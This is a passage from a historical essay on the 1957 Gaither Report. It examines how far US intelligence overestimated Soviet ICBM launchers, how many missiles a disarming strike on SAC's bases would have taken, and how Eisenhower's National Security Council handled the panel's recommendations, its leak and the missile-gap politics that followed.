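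The panel was no more alarmed about the Soviet economy than the intelligence agencies were. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), which the agencies agreed on five days after the panel reported, put Soviet output at about 40 per cent of American output in 1956 and projected 45 per cent by 1962. It also estimated that Soviet defence spending, measured in dollars, already equalled American spending. Dollar comparisons tend to overstate the Soviet effort, because they price a badly paid conscript at an American soldier's wage.

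### Missiles year by year

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares several of the agencies' forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had. The table adds the December 1957 estimate, the first after the Gaither Report.

| | Estimate of December 1957 | Estimate of early 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Actual launchers |
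|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 100 to 500 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | More than 100, perhaps 500 | 140 to 200 | 50 to 100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 500 | 250 to 350 | 100 to 200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | | 350 to 450 | 150 to 300 | 91 |

The first column counts missiles that the Soviet Union could have had with trained crews, and the others count launchers. The agencies' 1957 projection assumed two missiles per launcher, so 500 missiles meant 250 launchers. Comparing launchers with launchers halves the error for 1962, but the estimate is still more than six times the actual number.

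Russian accounts published since the Soviet Union collapsed differ slightly from the last column. They count about six launch pads for the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, including those at the test range. Western analysts called the missile the SS-6, and a version of it launched Sputnik.

The foreword that the Joint Committee on Defense Production printed with the report in 1976 contains a smaller mistake. It puts the Soviet force "at the time of the Gaither report" at probably fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs. In November 1957 the Soviet Union had none. It had launched four test missiles, the first two of which failed, and two satellites. The foreword's estimate fits 1960 or 1961, and may have been meant for those years. It is also a little unfair to the panel, which never claimed that the Soviet Union already had ICBMs in service. The panel's claim was about 1959 and should be compared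 with the end of that year, when the first launch pad was just becoming ready.

American intelligence agencies knew very little about Soviet missiles while the panel worked. The CIA's March 1957 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, described the agencies' intelligence on particular missile systems as deficient. The CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), which reviewed earlier estimates that same month, found firm evidence "still extremely meager". According to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik.

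The agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing of 11 December, shows them moving that date to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The panel had already departed from the agencies' written forecast by choosing 1959 in its report of 7 November, perhaps because its members had talked to officials who were revising their views after Sputnik. The agencies were also forecasting only a first capability, meaning up to ten prototype missiles, whereas the panel wrote of a significant force that could leave SAC almost completely vulnerable.

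### How the gap closed

The intelligence agencies began to push back their forecasts as the dates approached. In November 1958 they concluded that the Soviet Union would probably reach 100 and then 500 missiles about a year later than they had forecast in August. In August 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, called in a group of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. A year earlier the group had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but there had been only 15. It decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not the crash effort the agencies had believed it to be. It still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

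In February 1960, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had found an ICBM launch site. An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected sites that spring and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force had withheld a long list of suspected sites, and the group's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally demand it from his own service.

Soviet crews shot down the U-2 on 1 May 1960 while it was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other targets. Parkinson and Potter think the pictures would have identified launch facilities at both places and cast doubt on the estimates. Without the pictures, the agencies agreed on even less. In August 1960 they published three forecasts for mid-1963 (200, 400 and 700 missiles) and 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1961, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet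 Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy expected 50 missiles, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Even the lowest of these figures was more than ten times the actual number.

In December 1960 a Corona satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. Around the same time, analysts worked out that a new missile had exploded at Tyuratam on 24 October, killing Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. The new missile was a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to replace the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent.

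Better satellite pictures in June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes, which interpreters recognised because they looked like the installations at the test range. Officials wrote in a memorandum, since published by the State Department, that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". In September the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They thought this force was a grave threat to some American cities but only "a limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and still estimated about 50.

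Even this estimate was several times too high for 1961, partly because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half the likely areas. But it forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91. Four days after the agencies approved the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of the gap, printed its main conclusion in The Washington Post.

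### What a country could build

The overestimate began when analysts who lacked direct evidence of Soviet missile production made inferences from Soviet industry. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the agencies admitted that they did not know which factories were working on the missile and had no direct evidence of preparations to build it in quantity. But they knew that Soviet industry had the necessary skills, that central planning could direct resources quickly, and that Soviet leaders would gain a great deal from having ICBMs first. They concluded that the leaders would spend whatever it took.

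To see whether the Soviet economy could bear the cost, the agencies worked out a programme of 500 missiles. They assumed that output would peak at about 40 a month and that the missiles and their bases would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion. They wrote that they had chosen 500 arbitrarily and had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a programme. But the conclusions gave 500 as the number it could probably have two or three years after its first missiles. The CIA also sent out those conclusions separately, so some officials read the number without the admission that nobody had seen any sign of production.

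The analysts could not know that the Soviet leaders did not want many of these missiles. The SS-6 burned supercooled fuel that its crew could not leave in the tanks for long, and each pad needed enormous support facilities. By 1961 the agencies believed that in about 1958 the leaders had decided to deploy only a few and to continue with a smaller missile that could stay fuelled. The leaders spent heavily on missiles, but mostly on shorter-range ones. By September 1961 the agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The Gaither panel had been right that the Soviet Union was already producing the 700-mile type.

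Analysts kept counting factories for years. In the estimate of early 1960, the low forecast was based on the output of one missile plant and the high forecast on the output of two. Shortly before Dulles defended the new figures in the Senate, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained that analysts now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do as well as what it could do. They had also begun to ask what outsiders would be able to see of a large missile programme. American contractors helped Inlow calculate that 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

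The comparison with the United States was also uneven. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that officials compared the American missiles already in the budget with the number the Soviet Union might have in future. The Gaither panel itself thought the United States could have 600 ICBMs by mid-1963. There was hardly a gap in what the two countries could build, and the United States was well ahead in what each had decided to build, though nobody in Washington knew what the Soviet Union had decided.

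The panel also left out how likely the Soviet leaders were to attack. The agencies agreed that Soviet aims were expansionist, but in their November estimate they judged that the leaders were unlikely to start a general war, or to run a grave risk of one, in the next five years. The Air Force accepted this judgement, though it disagreed with another part of the same paragraph of the estimate.

### Reading a test as a deployment

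By December 1957 the agencies knew of four launches from Tyuratam. Soviet statements described the first two, in August and September, as ICBM tests, and the other two launched satellites. The agencies decided that "for practical purposes" ICBM flight testing had begun on 21 August. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff dissented because he thought the first two launches had mainly been trials for the satellites and the real ICBM tests had not begun.

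The agencies then estimated that the Soviets would make 20 to 50 test flights, at a rate that could rise to three or four a month, and have a first missile unit in service by mid-1959 at the latest. They had reason to expect this pace, because crews at the older range at Kapustin Yar had fired 22 shorter-range missiles in August 1957 alone. But the SS-6 was a much larger and more awkward rocket, and by August 1959 it had flown about 25 times, roughly once a month.

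Analysts continued to misread Soviet missile tests even when they had far more of them to study. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960, the intelligence agencies reported that they could not establish a production rate or identify any ICBM site apart from the test range. They still believed that production was under way, because more than two years had passed since the first tests, most tests had succeeded, and testing had become more frequent since early 1959. Nikita Khrushchev's public boasts seemed to support this, and CIA analysts had accepted his claim of mass production as fact. The tests were good evidence that the missile worked but weak evidence that the Soviets were deploying it, since the same rocket was also the mainstay of their space programme.

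### Extending the line

The panel's most striking economic claim was that Soviet military spending might be double American spending within ten years. If the two started roughly equal and American spending stayed flat, Soviet spending would have to grow by about 7.2 per cent a year. The panel's own figures imply that Soviet output was growing by about 5¼ per cent a year, so the military share of output would have to rise by about a fifth over the decade. At the agencies' 6 per cent growth, the share would need to rise by about an eighth.

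The 1950s were a poor guide to the next decade, though neither increase is impossible for a dictatorship. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union was equipping its air force with jets, building up its first nuclear weapons and fighting a proxy war in Korea. In November 1957 the agencies noted that Khrushchev's promises of more housing and food competed with defence and investment, and that this competition had already helped to sink the current five-year plan. Khrushchev had also cut the armed forces by about two million men between 1955 and 1958.

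The projection also assumed that American military spending would not grow, because Eisenhower wanted to hold the defence budget at $38 billion. If it had grown with the economy, at the panel's rate of 3½ per cent a year, Soviet spending after ten years would have been about 1.4 times American spending, not twice. The projection makes sense as a warning about what Eisenhower's ceiling might lead to, but as a forecast it left out the likelihood that American governments would respond, as the next one did.

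### What U-2 photographs could have settled

Only some panel members saw the most sensitive intelligence, which very probably included U-2 results. This restricted access might seem to explain the false alarm, since a U-2 had photographed the Tyuratam range in August 1957.

Photographs from 1957 could not have disproved a forecast for 1959. Everyone agreed that the Soviet Union had no ICBMs in service yet, so pessimists and optimists alike would have expected to see no launch sites. The agencies thought a simple above-ground site would take 9 to 15 months to build, so one started in the summer of 1958 could have been finished in time. Only later photographs of the right places could show that nobody was building sites, and the few flights that Eisenhower allowed left large areas uncovered.

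The photographs would have been more useful as a warning about the forecasting method. Members who knew that the Air Force's Bison bomber figures had proved badly wrong in 1956 had good reason to distrust a missile forecast that analysts had also inferred from what Soviet factories could build.

Fear of being surprised again probably counted for more than secrecy. The atomic bomb, the ICBM and Sputnik had all come earlier than most Americans expected. Because too high an estimate wastes money while too low an estimate might lead to the loss of a country's bombers, a prudent planner may reasonably plan around a high one. The problem comes when officials treat that estimate as the most likely outcome. The panel invited this mistake by writing that the Soviet Union would "probably" have a significant force by 1959.

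### How many missiles would a disarming strike have taken?

When the National Security Council discussed the report in January 1958, Killian asked whether SAC's bombers would really be critically vulnerable to a surprise missile attack in 1959 or 1960, according to the council's published minutes. The panel had not given the numbers needed to answer him. It assumed megaton warheads and early missiles that missed by "several miles", but did not say how many missiles there would be or how often they would work.

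About a year later, Brockway McMillan gave Eisenhower a fuller set of assumptions in a briefing for the Science Advisory Committee. According to his *An Analysis of Technical Factors in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, a one-megaton explosion would destroy parked bombers up to 3½ miles away. McMillan assumed that 60 per cent of Soviet missiles would work and that half of those would land within 3⅓ miles of the target, a distance engineers call the circular error probable (CEP).

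If missiles scatter evenly around the aiming point in the usual way, the chance that one lands within a distance R is 1 − ½^((R/CEP)²), or about 53 per cent with McMillan's figures. Only 60 per cent of the missiles work, so a single missile has a 32 per cent chance of destroying a base. If five missiles are fired at each base, as McMillan also assumed, the chance that all five fail is 0.68⁵, so a base has roughly a 15 per cent chance of surviving.

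The table repeats the calculation for the 31 bases SAC had at the time of the report, and also uses the agencies' less favorable figures from December 1957. The last row uses a three-megaton warhead, which is closer to what the SS-6 carried. Its blast reaches about 1.4 times as far.

| Assumptions | Chance that one missile destroys a base | Missiles per base for odds of about 85% | Missiles for 31 bases |
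|---|---|---|---|
| CEP 3⅓ miles, 60% work, one megaton | 32% | 5 | 155 |
| CEP 5 miles, 50% work, one megaton | 14% | 12 | about 370 |
| CEP 5 miles, 50% work, three megatons | 25% | 7 | about 220 |

McMillan's own total for 1959 was 200, because he added missiles to hit air defence and communication centres. He thought that even half as many could deal "a destructive blow". On his assumptions, a hundred missiles spread over the 31 bases would indeed destroy about 22 of them, but on the agencies' assumptions of 1957 they would destroy only about 12.

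The Soviet Union had four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Four missiles fired at four bases would have destroyed one base on average and left SAC with thirty bases. A second salvo would have come some hours later, when SAC's crews already knew that a war had begun. McMillan estimated that SAC could get about 40 more bombers off the ground with each extra minute, so a disarming strike had to land 100 or more missiles within about five minutes.

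The number of Soviet launchers did not pass 155 until some time between mid-1963 and 1965, and by then the requirement had changed. Shelters that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch would shrink the destructive radius of a one-megaton warhead from 3½ miles to ¾ of a mile. McMillan thought it would then take almost 200 missiles to be certain of destroying one target. At the odds used in the table, the same formula gives about 90. By the mid-1960s the United States had hardened many of its new missile sites and had Polaris submarines on patrol. By these figures, the Soviet Union was never close to being able to carry out the attack that the panel feared.

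### What the panel got right

Defenders of the report can correctly say that SAC was vulnerable to Soviet bombers in 1957 even without a large Soviet missile force. If 62 bombers had attacked SAC's 31 bases, two to each base, and each bomber had an even chance of getting through, they would be expected to destroy about 23 bases. The Soviet Union could probably have found that many bombers if its crews were willing to fly one way. The panel based its finding on the exercise times its members had seen in Omaha, so it did not need a forecast.

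The defence does not extend to the report's warning about 1959. The panel called the next two years critical because a Soviet missile attack without warning might disarm SAC, but such an attack needed well over a hundred missiles. A small force could kill millions of people in American cities but could not disarm SAC.

The panel's recommendations also depended on the Soviet numbers to different degrees. Keeping bombers on alert, spreading them over more airfields and improving the radar were worthwhile whether the Soviets had 60 bombers or 500 missiles. Radar stations in the Arctic take years to build, so the government had to order them before it knew how many missiles there would be. Polaris was also a good investment in either case, because a submarine's safety depends on staying hidden and hardly at all on the size of the enemy's missile force. The panel wanted about 18 submarines, and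 the Navy eventually built 41. But the stated purpose of the proposed increase from 80 ICBMs to 600 was to match an early Soviet force that did not exist.

The Gaither Report was also right to call for hard intelligence, which its own forecast needed. Between 1957 and 1961, photographs, a spy and a count of test flights changed the estimates much more than better reasoning about Soviet factories did. If Eisenhower had been able to wait for the facts, he would have learned that he could safely buy fewer missiles but should still put the bombers on alert.

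The Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force. CIA analysts put it at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, in the paper reposted by The Black Vault. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agencies tended to make the opposite error in the 1960s and forecast too small a force, because analysts did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

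## What did Eisenhower do with the Gaither Report, and what did its leak change?

Eisenhower heard the Gaither panel's warning twice in four days, and the first time he disputed its most alarming date. Gaither and several colleagues gave him a preview at the White House on 4 November 1957. According to the notes, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Gaither summarised the panel's findings, including the forecast that Soviet ICBMs would make SAC highly vulnerable by 1959.

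Eisenhower thought American forces were stronger than the panel did. He said aircraft would remain the main weapon for the next five years, and that the United States could deliver the greater blow during that time. He put the truly critical period five years off, which was closer to the truth than the panel's date of 1959.

Eisenhower's argument about bases was weaker. He said the overseas airfields let SAC disperse widely, but RAND's analysts had found those airfields the most exposed of all. In his 1959 briefing to Eisenhower, McMillan left nearly all overseas forces out of his charts because Soviet aircraft and shorter-range missiles could reach them.

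Eisenhower agreed with the panel about dispersing SAC, which he said was going very slowly, and accepted that defence spending would have to rise above $38 billion. He gave shelters a low priority. John McCloy told him they would cost about $100 for each life they might save, but Eisenhower did not see how the nation could survive as an organised society if half its cities and industry were gone.

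Eisenhower also raised a question the panel had not studied, which was how long Americans would carry a heavy load. They would do it for a couple of years, he said, but it was very hard to get them to commit indefinitely. Someone had advised him to call for a burst of effort and not to mention a problem that might last forty years. He thought that would be inaccurate, and he did not want "government by crisis".

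### The Council meeting of 7 November

Three days later, nearly five weeks after Sputnik, five members of the panel presented the full report to the National Security Council. Sprague gave the main recommendations. Wiesner spoke on air defence, Webster on shelters, Robert Calkins of the Brookings Institution on costs, and Foster on the organisation of the Pentagon. Robert Lovett then said that the advisers had reached their conclusions against their own inclination. He thought the situation was grim but that there was "light at the end of the tunnel".

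The presentations left little time for discussion. Eisenhower asked whether the panel wanted to bring back government controls on the economy, which he had abolished on taking office. McCloy answered that protecting SAC and improving air defence would not need them, though he was less sure about shelters. Eisenhower said the government must neither panic nor become complacent, and Sputnik might even have been helpful.

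John Foster Dulles objected that the panel had considered only the military part of the contest with the Soviet Union. He argued that the Soviets had made their greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height, and had gained little since, although they now had nuclear weapons. He warned that if the United States spent too much on arms and shelters, it might have nothing left for the economic struggle. He also said that if Americans built shelters and the Europeans could not, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies". But he endorsed the panel's first priority, a force that could always do enough damage to deter a Soviet attack.

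Eisenhower said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever its effect on the people, but that his government could not. The Treasury gave no view that day. The National Security Council asked the Treasury, the Budget Bureau and the Council of Economic Advisers to comment on the costs by 15 December, and sent the other recommendations to the departments with the same deadline.

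That evening Eisenhower spoke on television about science and national security. Frank Stanton, the president of the Columbia Broadcasting System and one of the panel's advisers, had urged him on 4 November to speak soon and from the White House. Eisenhower announced in the broadcast that Killian, who had led the earlier panel, would become his special assistant for science and technology. In that role Killian would help him judge the Gaither panel's work.

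Killian's appointment gave him no authority over weapons programmes. Two weeks later J. Sterling Livingston, a Harvard business professor, said in a talk printed in Livingston and Foster's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (1958) that the appointment would not address the central problem unless Killian or a civilian agency had full control of long-range weapons development. Eisenhower had already told the panel that he would not go that far because his advisers said missile work was so embedded in the armed services that removing it would cause delay.

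### What the Pentagon accepted

Cutler's staff sorted the agencies' replies for the Council's meeting of 6 January 1958. According to the State Department's text of his briefing note, the agencies fully accepted some of the panel's 26 recommendations, partly accepted others, and wanted to study a third group. They rejected only one outright, the blast shelters for SAC's aircraft. The Defense Department argued that shelters would not protect the runways or reduce radiation, and that putting more bombers on alert and spreading them over more bases was better value.

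| Measure | The panel's request | Position in January 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers able to take off within the warning time | Possibly 500 | 157 at the time; 515 planned by mid-1959 |
| Dispersal of SAC | Other military airfields, perhaps commercial ones | From 31 SAC bases to 44 by mid-1959 and 52 by mid-1960; other airfields under study |
| ICBMs by mid-1963 | 600 | 130 |
| IRBMs by the end of 1960 | 240 | 120 |
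| Polaris submarines | About 18 | 3 in the budget; a Navy plan for 9 under study |
| Defence of cities against missiles | Earliest possible date | Urgent research, with no decision to install anything |
| Forces for small wars | Larger | Deferred until a further study |
| Blast shelters for SAC aircraft | For a large part of the force | Refused |

The alert target in the first row applied to a bomber attack, which would give SAC between half an hour and two hours to react. For a missile attack, the plan was to have only a fifth of the force ready to leave within 15 minutes by mid-1960.

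The department's largest cut was in the number of ICBMs, the request that depended most on the forecast of Soviet missiles. Eisenhower was also cautious because he worried about producing missiles before the services had fully tested them, according to the National Security Council (1958) minutes of the 6 January meeting. He wanted to buy the number that was absolutely necessary and then hold production steady until the designs were better. He said he was most interested in the report's treatment of the alert and the country's retaliatory power.

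Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the meeting that his department had picked out the most essential measures, at perhaps half the cost of the panel's proposals. The figures in Cutler's note fit this estimate. The department expected to spend $2.64 billion above the $38 billion level over fiscal years 1958 and 1959, while the panel had asked for $4.73 billion in 1959 alone.

Not all of the extra money was a response to the panel. Sputnik had already made an increase likely. When a Treasury official asked on 16 January whether the 1959 defence budget included the Gaither measures, Cutler and Killian said it did not. In federal accounts that define defence more broadly, spending rose from about $45 billion in fiscal 1957 to $49 billion in 1959, then fell to $48 billion in 1960. The panel's programme would have added almost $9 billion in 1960.

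The Council also ordered a dozen reports during 1958 on whether to do more, and some probably led to increases. By early 1959, according to McMillan, the government planned 180 Atlas and Titan missiles and nine Polaris submarines carrying 144 missiles between them.

### Why the Council refused the shelters

The Council spent most of its 16 January meeting on fallout shelters (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*). Leo Hoegh, who had succeeded Peterson as civil defence administrator, supported the panel. He repeated its estimate of the lives shelters might save and said they would cost each person no more than a year's car insurance. He wanted $750 million to start the programme in fiscal 1959.

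Dulles replied that a country cannot easily keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at once. American policy was to prevent war by threatening retaliation, and "burrowing into the ground" would weaken the will to carry out the threat. Hoegh and the panel had claimed that shelters would strengthen deterrence. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that if finished shelters would deter the Soviet Union, starting to build them might tempt it to strike before they were ready.

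Neil McElroy, the new secretary of defense, doubted that city people would pay for a shelter programme that left cities unprotected. His home town had just voted down a bond for a modest civil defence scheme. Killian corrected him, explaining that a fallout shelter in a city protects people if the bombs fall somewhere else, such as on a Strategic Air Command base. But nobody disputed McElroy's political judgement, and Nixon predicted a "fantastic boondoggle" if the plan went to Congress.

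Nixon also questioned the purpose of shelters. He thought the country would be finished whether an attack killed 40 million people with shelters or 60 million without them, and doubted that the difference would matter to the Soviet Union. Eisenhower agreed that nobody could talk of recovery after losses on that scale, but said shelters might help if better air defence could reduce the damage to "manageable proportions". Harold Stassen answered that deterrence could fail, and that survivors would be demoralised to find that their government had built no shelters.

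The Council knew little about Soviet shelters. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, thought there might be enough for one sixth of Soviet city dwellers, but he called the figure a guess and said an earlier estimate had probably been too high. The American embassy in Moscow had found few signs of a shelter programme.

At this meeting, Treasury Under Secretary Fred Scribner agreed with the panel that the country could afford the highest-value measures without new taxes. He opposed borrowing for shelters and said the government should cut taxes if the economy needed help. Budget Bureau charts showed a deficit of $19 billion over five years if shelters were added to the first group of measures, and $36 billion if the panel's further contingency items were included too. The panel had expected a deficit of about $11 billion for its main programme. Eisenhower thought even the bureau's charts were too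 optimistic because, in his experience, the later years of every military programme cost more than first estimated.

Yet the economists did not think money should settle the matter. Raymond Saulnier, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, said that if the country needed shelters, it could find the money and materials. The Council recorded that cost had been one element in its decision but "not the determining" one. This seems a fair account, although Dulles's fear that shelters would crowd out foreign aid was partly about money.

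The Council adopted the "concept" of fallout shelter but decided not to start a nationwide programme. It asked a committee to suggest ways of carrying out the concept. In March 1958, according to the State Department, the Council approved research and a limited number of prototypes.

### The leak and the campaigners

At the end of the 7 November meeting, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to test how long the report's secrets could be kept. Six weeks later, on 20 December, *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story about it by Chalmers Roberts. A review quoted with the online text of Livingston and Foster gives the headline as "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril". Roberts wrote that the panel portrayed the United States as on its way to becoming a second-class power.

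The leak came too late to shape the agencies' replies, which the Council's staff had compiled by 16 December. It mainly affected what the public knew. According to the 6 January minutes, the story contained most of the panel's recommendations, but Nixon and Gordon Gray, the director of defense mobilization, complained that the press had made the report sound much worse than it was. Roberts's readers had no official text to check his story against, so they could not see that the panel thought SAC could already deliver a decisive attack if it struck first, or that it had priced its most urgent measures at a level existing taxes could cover.

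Some panel members began pressing their case before the story appeared. Foster and Livingston both spoke at a confidential meeting of businessmen on 21 November, and the talks came out as a book the following year. In December Foster gave a dinner at his Washington home, with Nixon among the guests, to discuss how to alert the public. Paul Nitze wrote privately to Dulles in November, suggesting that Dulles step down as secretary of state in favor of another Republican.

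Eisenhower had partly invited this. On 4 November he told the panel that universities, business and people with government experience must organise groups "to put across the needs of the situation". Foster replied that only the president could do it. Eisenhower tried, with television speeches on 7 and 13 November, but a mild stroke on 25 November interrupted the series. After that, people who thought the danger more urgent than he did led the public discussion.

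### Why Eisenhower kept the report secret

On 6 January the Council discussed what to give Congress. Gray wanted to release a summary because the rumours were worse than the text. Nixon saw no particular problem in publishing the recommendations but thought publishing the timetable would be dangerous because of its effect on allies and other countries. Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson suggested briefing selected members of Congress orally. Cutler strongly opposed any written version. Eisenhower had not ruled out a summary.

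Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for the report, but Eisenhower eventually refused to release it. He replied in January that citizens advised presidents on the understanding that their advice would stay confidential, and that presidents could not assemble such groups otherwise. The argument has some force, since the panel's members had criticised the Pentagon frankly and some had seen very sensitive intelligence. But after the *Post* had printed the main recommendations, secrecy protected mostly the timetable and the panel's caveats. Gwertzman (1973) adds in *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.*, a *New York Times* report, that Eisenhower maintained the panel's conclusions mattered no more than those of other study groups. He could not easily prove this while he kept the text from his critics.

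### A second alarm, in public

In the first week of January 1958 another private group published a similar warning. Nelson Rockefeller, a former adviser to Eisenhower, had set up a large study of national problems with money from his family's foundation, and Henry Kissinger directed it. Its volume on defence, *International Security: The Military Aspect*, warned that the balance of power would shift to the Soviet side unless the United States changed course. It called for reorganising the Pentagon, building fallout shelters and raising defence spending by about $3 billion each year for several years. After four such increases, annual spending would be about $12 billion higher, roughly the peak cost of the Gaither programme.

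Many readers thought the two studies confirmed each other. They were not entirely independent, because James Perkins, who had helped lead the Gaither panel's work on shelters, also sat on Rockefeller's panel. The Rockefeller report had no secret estimates to cite, but anyone could buy it and argue with it. For most people, it was the closest available substitute for the Gaither Report, which Eisenhower was withholding.

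### From the Senate to the 1960 election

Johnson's Preparedness Subcommittee had opened hearings on missiles and satellites on 25 November, almost a month before the leak. The Gaither claims therefore gave the senators new arguments in an inquiry that Sputnik had prompted. In January the subcommittee made seventeen recommendations, several of which resembled the panel's, including a stronger and more dispersed SAC and faster missile programmes. Quarles had predicted in the Council that Congress would support perhaps as many as 100 missile submarines.

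The argument then narrowed from the whole balance of forces to the number of ICBMs. The Office of the Historian lists a six-page letter about a missile gap that Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, sent Eisenhower on 29 August 1958. That month John Kennedy, then a senator, warned of a dangerous period in which the United States would lag behind the Soviet Union. The Gaither panel was only one source for these claims, since the intelligence agencies' forecasts, which reached senators through briefings and leaks, also supported them.

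Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign against Nixon, and Nitze and Wiesner both advised him. Republicans were also divided. In July 1960 Nixon met Rockefeller, by then governor of New York, and agreed to a joint statement calling for stronger defences, which irritated Eisenhower. Gwertzman judged that the Gaither Report had contributed to the general impression of a gap by the election. Nobody can show that it decided the result, since Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 per cent and almost any issue might have made the difference.

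In February 1961 Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. His remark embarrassed the White House, and Kennedy enlarged the missile programmes anyway. Foster, a Republican, became the first director of Kennedy's new arms control agency later that year.

### Killian's second analysis

Early in 1959, Killian's office gave Eisenhower a different kind of warning. Killian told him the purpose was to give certain programmes higher priority, not to suggest a larger military budget. McMillan then asked how large a force the Soviet Union would need to destroy the bombers and missiles based in the United States, and how many the United States could still launch after an attack.

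The first answer was his figure of about 200 missiles for 1959. The second depended on how well Soviet crews timed their attack. McMillan's main case assumed a ragged attack, with missiles arriving over a full hour and SAC already at peak readiness. The United States would then have about 700 bombers and missiles left at the end of the period. But if 100 to 300 missiles landed within the first five minutes, about 130 bombers would escape in mid-1960 and almost none in mid-1961.

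McMillan concluded that the American position was unclear. He stressed that charts make estimates look like facts, and he showed the Soviet missile force in mid-1961 as a range, from 100 to 500. Even the low end was far too high, but one of his conclusions did not depend on an accurate count. A force that survives only by taking off quickly makes both governments hurry in a crisis, which is dangerous in itself. He said that to restore stability, the country needed retaliation that was certain to happen and that an attacker could see was certain.

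Getting it meant hardening and dispersing missiles, or keeping them moving. For the bombers he proposed shelters, extra runways, infra-red sensors to detect missile launches, and automatic alarms to alert every base when one was hit. The alarms could be ready by mid-1960, but nobody had funded them. He thought the Pentagon could pay for most of this by moving money from programmes that "do not attack the heart of the problem".

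His aircraft shelters were much like those in the one Gaither recommendation that the Pentagon had refused. SAC never built them, but the Air Force put most of its later missiles in underground silos.

### Calm, slow or both

Stephen Ambrose, in his biography *Eisenhower: The President* (1984), praised Eisenhower's calm response to Sputnik and his refusal to be rushed into a huge arms programme. The case for this view is good on missiles. At the Council meeting of 16 January 1958, Allen Dulles reported that the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower said, "shooting from the hip", that the Soviets were probably having trouble, because armies test a weapon more often as it nears completion. Strauss suggested that they might instead be satisfied with the missile. Eisenhower was guessing, but he considered what Soviet crews were doing as well as what Soviet factories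 could make.

Eisenhower was slower than necessary to protect the Strategic Air Command (SAC). He had asked about its vulnerability in 1955, yet only a tenth of its bombers were on alert in January 1958. A year later his own scientists urged "in the strongest terms" that the government carry out dispersal and hardening faster than it planned. These measures were mostly the cheaper ones, and the case for them did not depend on a Soviet missile lead. David Snead, in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (1999), argues that the panel influenced Eisenhower's programmes more than earlier writers had allowed. The growth of the alert force and of Polaris supports his argument, though Sputnik and Congress also added pressure for both.

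Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) makes the more damaging criticism, that Eisenhower's policy was prudent but he failed to convince the public of it. Eisenhower's best evidence against the alarm came from the U-2, and he could not reveal it without admitting to the flights. But he could still have published the summary of the Gaither Report that Gray wanted, without the timetable, and explained which measures he was adopting and why he had refused the rest. Instead, for three years, his critics described the report to the public while he declined to discuss its contents.

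Kennedy also refused to release the report. *The New York Times* applied for it under new classification rules that took effect in June 1972, and the National Security Council turned the newspaper down that October. The *Times* appealed to a review committee chaired by Eisenhower's son John, which overruled the Council and released the report in January 1973. According to Gwertzman, the committee had never before overruled an agency that wanted to keep a document secret.

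## Why is one panel remembered as foresight and the other as false alarm?

The Gaither panel's reputation owes a good deal to its critics, and the Killian panel's to its chairman. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the Gaither Report in April 1976 as a caution. Senator William Proxmire wrote in the opening letter that officials and analysts were once again voicing fears of Soviet nuclear superiority. According to the foreword, Americans heard every year that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them or had just done so. A year later Killian published a memoir, *Sputnik, Scientists, and Eisenhower*, with his own account of the U-2 and the missile programmes.

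The record supports much of both reputations, but it does not show why two panels under the same committee, less than three years apart, turned out so differently. Historians and former members have pointed to who served on each panel, the questions it answered, its access to secrets, its working methods, the shock of Sputnik and Eisenhower's trust in it.

### Many of the same people

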